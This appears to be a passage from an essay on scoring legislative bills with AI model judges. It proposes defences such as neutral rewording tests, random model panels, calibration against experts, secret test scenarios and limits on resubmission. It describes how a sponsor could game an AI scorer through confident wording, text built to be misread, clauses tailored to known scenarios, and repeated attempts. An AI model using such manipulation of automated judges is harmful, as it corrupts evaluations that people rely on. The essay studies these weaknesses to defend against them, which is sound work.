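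A fixed template would narrow that choice, especially if drafters had to use the bill's own terms. Two drafters could work separately and compare their lists, and the senator could have a week to correct errors before scoring. These steps would be slow and expensive for 400 bills. Software could write the first draft of each list, but a sponsor might word section 11 so that the software misreads it, so a lawyer would still have to check the list against the bill. A template also suits duties and fines better than unusual ideas, which could lose points because they have no obvious place in it.

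### A rewording test

To find out how much the senator's prose affected the score, the scoring office asks five drafters to write neutral versions of the bill. All five versions contain every item on the list, and the same judge scores them.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Submitted text | 62 |
| Neutral version 1 | 54 |
| Neutral version 2 | 55 |
| Neutral version 3 | 53 |
| Neutral version 4 | 56 |
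| Neutral version 5 | 57 |
| Average of the neutral versions | 55 |

The submitted text scored 7 points above the neutral average, and all five neutral versions scored below the pass mark of 60. The neutral scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a sixth neutral version would have a 95 percent chance of scoring between 50.2 and 59.8. The bill therefore passed because of its wording. If the office uses the neutral average as the official score, the bill gets 55 and its wording adds no points.

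Before accusing anyone, the office should score the submitted text several more times. If the repeated scores ranged from 54 to 62, the original 62 was probably luck. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses this kind of control. It reverses a rating scale so that low numbers mean high quality, converts the scores back, and compares the changes with those that occur when a judge repeats its scoring on the original scale.

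The neutral versions also have to keep the bill's substance. A version that left out the fines would deserve a lower score. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a software setting cut some machine-written test answers to a few words. This produced a large, statistically robust but false 32-point difference between languages, and more data would only have made it look more certain. A lawyer who doesn't know the scores should compare every neutral version with the list.

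The test must also compare versions of the same bill. If the office compared all confidently worded bills with all plain ones, it could mistake a difference in quality for an effect of wording. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found a similar error in a test for racial bias in automated decisions. The wording of the instructions seemed to change the size of the bias, but the effect disappeared when the comparison used the same applications throughout.

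The ends of the scale can also create a false bias. Suppose confident wording would add 7 points to any bill's score if the scale had no upper limit. A bill that merits 55 gets 62, but one that merits 97 gets only 100. The office might conclude that the judge is more susceptible to confident wording in weak bills, even though the limit of 100 caused the whole difference.

*CoMPASS* (2026), which measures whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachments, ran into this problem at the bottom of a scale. The researchers had registered their tests in advance, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Each test subtracted a chatbot's score in control cases from its score in the cases of interest. One judge gave the control cases an average of 0.29. A second judge, which almost never used the lowest mark, 0, gave them 1.21. This higher baseline raised the number of comparisons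 showing a negative effect from 1 to 8 out of 24, although both judges ranked the chatbots almost identically. Pre-registration did not prevent this, and the researchers found it only because they repeated the analysis with another judge.

A judge can also correctly identify which texts are better but misjudge how much better they are. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a human expert agreed on which versions of computer code were better, but the gap between the model's scores was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Either could have been wrong, since there was only one human rater and 20 pairs of texts. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains why scoring more texts wouldn't show which was wrong. If a judge makes different errors on the two kinds of text being compared, a larger sample repeats those errors. Human ratings of both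 kinds can show how large the errors are.

For the senator's bill, experts could score the submitted text and a neutral version without knowing which is which. If they give both versions 55, the wording is affecting the judge's score. If they also score the original 7 points higher, either the neutral version left out some of the bill's substance or the wording swayed the experts too.

Five extra scorings cost very little, so most of the expense is in writing and checking the neutral versions. A rewording test can't detect a bill that sounds reassuring in every version but requires almost nothing, as a duty to "endeavour" to test models might.

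### Choosing and combining models

An official outside the scoring office should draw the models by lot after the senator submits the bill, so that she can't choose the ones likely to score it highest. The draw should exclude models related to the one that helped draft the bill, if the office knows which it was. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models favour text from their own family or from models that work similarly, though part of that preference can reflect real differences in quality.

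A lottery alone would be unfair, because models differ greatly in strictness. In a pre-registered audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, since a model that deducts 200 points from every essay still ranks them in the same order. On the legislature's scale, the 219-point gap would be 22 points, three times the effect of the senator's wording.

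The usual remedy is calibration. Experts score a set of texts, and the office corrects each model by its average difference from the experts. Sunkavalli tested this with a pass mark of 600. Judged by the human scores, one strict model wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays. Calibrating it on 100 human-scored essays cut wrong failures to 10 percent but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 percent, so about one essay in four still got the wrong result.

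Correcting a scorer's average score can't fix errors that depend on quality. On two of four sets of English essays, every model graded strong essays more harshly than weak ones. An AI policy scorer with that fault would penalize the best bills most, even if its average score was right.

The office also needs a better measure than simple agreement when it checks models against experts. If 90 out of 100 bills deserve to fail, a model that fails every bill agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time but can't identify a single good bill. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 models using about 541,000 judgments and found that simple agreement systematically overstates how well model judges tell good from bad.

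Suppose five calibrated models score the senator's bill from the restated list and give it 54, 55, 56, 57 and 75. The average is 59.4 and the median is 56. If someone managed to raise only the highest score by 3 points, the average would reach the pass mark, but the median would stay at 56. The median is therefore safer, as long as a proposer can't manipulate the scores of most of the panel.

The office should publish the disagreement as well as the median. In this case, the outlier might have treated the bar on lawsuits as an incentive for companies to test their models, while the others treated it as a loss of protection. This is a policy question that a legislator should answer, and the median alone would hide it.

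Adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each of k models has a typical error of s points and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, the typical error of their average is s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k). With five models and typical errors of 6 points, the average has a typical error of 2.7 points if the models' errors are independent but 4.9 points if the correlation is 0.6.

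Model judges often share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every judge was too generous about whether answers were understandable and too strict about whether they used relevant knowledge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. It also notes that combining judges reduces their individual variation but not the biases they share. *CARE* (2026) adds that combining many models' scores can compound biases. Restating every bill in the same compact form would do more to stop padding than adding a sixth model.

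The office should also give each model the rubric with its marks in several orders, because the order can change the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges with up to ten orderings. For the judges that benefited from averaging, five orderings gave about 85 percent of the improvement that ten did. Most of the judges were least biased on scales with three or five points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis on alternative scales. The office could have the models rate each part of the rubric from 1 to 5 and convert the results to a score out of 100.

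### Secret scenarios and a public baseline

A scorer like the one Barnett and colleagues built tests a policy on short stories about the future. If the senator knew that one story was about a chatbot helping a student make poison, she could add a clause forbidding exactly that. The score would rise even if the clause did nothing about other dangers.

The scoring office could write 30 stories, pick a few at random after submissions close, use the same ones for every bill in that round and publish them with the results. Sponsors couldn't tailor their bills to stories they hadn't seen, and they could challenge a biased or absurd story once it was published. But the office would have to keep replacing the stories it publishes, and a leak would give one sponsor a large advantage.

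Secrecy also lets the office cheat by swapping a story after reading the bills. To rule this out, the office could publish a hash of the stories before submissions open. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Sunkavalli used one for the plan of the essay study and acknowledged that a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not when somebody wrote it. The legislature would therefore need to print the hash in a dated public record.

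The senator could still object that judging her bill by a test she hasn't seen is unfair. Theory suggests that secrecy can help a regulator under some conditions, but the banks that sued the Fed had a reasonable complaint about hidden rules. The office can answer much of this objection by publishing the rubric, the pass mark and old stories in advance, and by hearing appeals before a rejection becomes final. If courts or legislators insist on full disclosure beforehand, the next best choice would be a large public set of stories, since it is harder to tailor a bill to 300 stories than to three.

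The baseline, by contrast, should be public, because sponsors need to know it to understand their scores. Suppose four of the six companies that the bill covers already pay for outside tests. If the baseline assumes that nobody tests models, the bill gets credit for six newly tested companies instead of two. The scorer should publish one baseline before the session and use it for all bills, as the CPB does for Dutch parties. A common baseline can still be wrong, but it prevents sponsors from choosing one that favors their own bills.

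The scorer should also look beyond the period that determines the score. Suppose the state would have 10 serious AI incidents a year without the bill. The tests reduce this to 8 for five years. After they end, the bar on lawsuits makes companies less careful, and incidents rise to 11. The bill prevents 10 incidents in its first five years and adds 5 in the next five. By the end of year 15 its net effect is zero, and each year after that it adds one more incident.

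A five-year score would leave out all of the later harm. Scoring ten years as well would reveal it, and so would a rule that no bill may leave the final year worse than the baseline. But a forecast of AI incidents 15 years ahead would be little more than a guess. The office could instead flag any benefit that expires before the exemption that came with it, which requires only the dates on the list.

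### Trying again

After the bill fails with a score of 55, the senator adds money for inspectors. This is a real improvement, and the neutral versions now average 57. Suppose the score from any single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. The bill then has about a 7 percent chance of reaching 60 by luck each time she submits it. With three attempts the chance is 19 percent, and with ten it is 50 percent. Averaging five runs for each attempt would almost eliminate this luck, at little cost.

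Averaging doesn't stop a sponsor from searching for better wording, so the office also needs to limit resubmissions. A simple rule would let her resubmit only if the list of duties, exemptions, dates and enforcement powers had changed, and no more than twice in a session. Counting attempts by the bill's contents would also keep her from getting around the limit by asking a colleague to submit the same bill under another name.

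The judge shouldn't see the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, sometimes adding a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a failing score. The note was generated at random, but seven of the models gave lower scores on average when it was included. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 points with GPT-4.1. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the note in only one case, and it did not reduce the overall effect on scores. If the judge sees the old 55, the senator could lose credit for a real improvement.

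A limit on attempts makes it harder for honest sponsors to improve, because they learn from feedback. Sponsors can also still practise privately on commercial models, and well-funded groups can do more of this than a small charity can. Choosing the models and stories at random makes practice less useful. The office could also give everyone the same practice tool, with old stories and detailed comments. That would narrow the gap between experienced sponsors and newcomers, but it would also help people who want to game the score.

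### Checking the scores against experts and events

Experts should read a sample of the bills in full and score them without seeing the software's results. They would check the restated lists as well as the scores. If three experts each spent four hours per bill on 40 of the 400 bills, the work would take 480 hours a year. Auditing one bill in ten is a weak deterrent unless the penalty is substantial, so a sponsor whose bill contained a false statement might lose her hearing for the session.

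The office has to choose the sample at random. If experts reviewed only bills whose sponsors had appealed, they would mostly see bills with low scores and conclude that the software was too strict, because sponsors rarely appeal against a score that is too high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that a standard method of correcting automated scores with human ones fails when the human-scored cases are not chosen at random. The office can still give extra attention to bills close to the pass mark, but it should keep those results out of the calibration.

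*Skewed Score* (2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a statistical model that could be used to analyse the results. The model estimates how much of a score comes from the text and how much from the grader or from features such as length. It can also give each estimate a range of uncertainty, which a small audit needs. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so we don't yet know how useful it would be for bills.

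Experts are an imperfect standard because they may disagree or favor the same fashionable ideas. The only independent check is what happens after a bill becomes law.

To make that check possible, the office should publish dated forecasts with each score. For the senator's bill, it might give a 70 percent chance that at least five of the six covered companies will publish outside tests by the end of 2029. One common measure of error squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error would be 0.09 if at least five publish and 0.49 if fewer do. A single forecast shows very little, but after a few hundred the office could see whether events it called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. This kind of comparison showed that the German banks' estimates of default were too low.

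*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends calibrating automated scores against a small set of trusted outcomes, and warns that uncalibrated scores can reverse a ranking. Calibration is harder for laws than for software. Testing under the senator's bill would not start until 2028. By the time the bill's effects were clear, the legislature would probably have replaced the models that scored it, so comparing their scores with the outcomes would assess a scorer no longer in use.

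Rejected bills never take effect, so if the scorer wrongly rejects a good bill, no outcome will reveal the mistake unless another state passes something similar. Early signs, such as whether the state has hired inspectors, would be available before outcomes are, but companies could satisfy some of them with trivial tests. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is therefore useful mainly for improving later scorers, and it offers little protection against a bill the legislature is considering now.

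### Who controls the assumptions?

Even if the senator couldn't game the scorer, the legislature's leaders could still favour their own bills by changing the rubric's weights or the baseline. A separate board should control the weights and the baseline, and its members' terms shouldn't end when the majority changes. The board should make changes only between sessions and publish the scores of a set of past bills under the old and new assumptions.

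The board should also choose the model, because an update can change scores as much as a new rubric can. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes shifted the average mark, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000, with some making the marking stricter and others more lenient. The largest shift would equal 13 points on the legislature's scale, almost twice the effect of the senator's wording. During the study, the provider withdrew access to one of the models.

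Regular checks can catch most such changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new models was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. The test is affordable, since the whole study made more than 110,000 requests to the models for about $460. The board could keep 100 old bills for this test and recalibrate whenever a model changes.

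Independence also has drawbacks. A board that has to consult the public before every change may leave a bad model in place, as happened with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A legislature that creates a board can also overrule it, although publishing the scores under both the board's and the legislature's assumptions would at least show voters how many points the scores changed.

### A pass mark or a published range

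The senator's original bill reaches the hearings committee with an official median score of 56 and a range from 54 to 75. If the cut-off is binding, the bill fails and nobody has to discuss it further. The alternative is to publish the range and the reasons for it, and require the committee to answer in writing. If the committee held a hearing despite the low median, it would have to explain which of the scorer's findings it rejected.

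A binding cut-off has advantages. Sponsors know what score they need, and a committee chair can't quietly make an exception for an ally. It also takes much less time than writing reasons for 400 decisions. Officials who had to respond to every score might soon copy the same paragraph into each reply, or follow the software because agreeing with it takes less explanation.

A cut-off can pass a bill that scores 61 and fail one that scores 59, although the scorer can't reliably tell them apart. Publishing a range instead reduces the incentive to game the score, because moving from 59 to 61 no longer changes the outcome by itself. Some incentive remains, since a higher range still helps a sponsor argue for the bill.

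Sunkavalli's results favour the range. If a calibrated model still misplaces a quarter of school essays, a legislature has little reason to trust it with an automatic decision on bills, which are harder to judge. But officials can ignore a range, as Congress showed when it passed the 2025 tax law with both cost estimates public. A duty to reply would need a penalty, such as a rule that the committee can't reject a bill or schedule its hearing until it has published its reasons.

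For the senator's bill, the committee would have to decide whether the bar on lawsuits encourages testing, as one model assumed, or removes a reason to be careful. It could also ask her why the bar is permanent when the tests end after five years.
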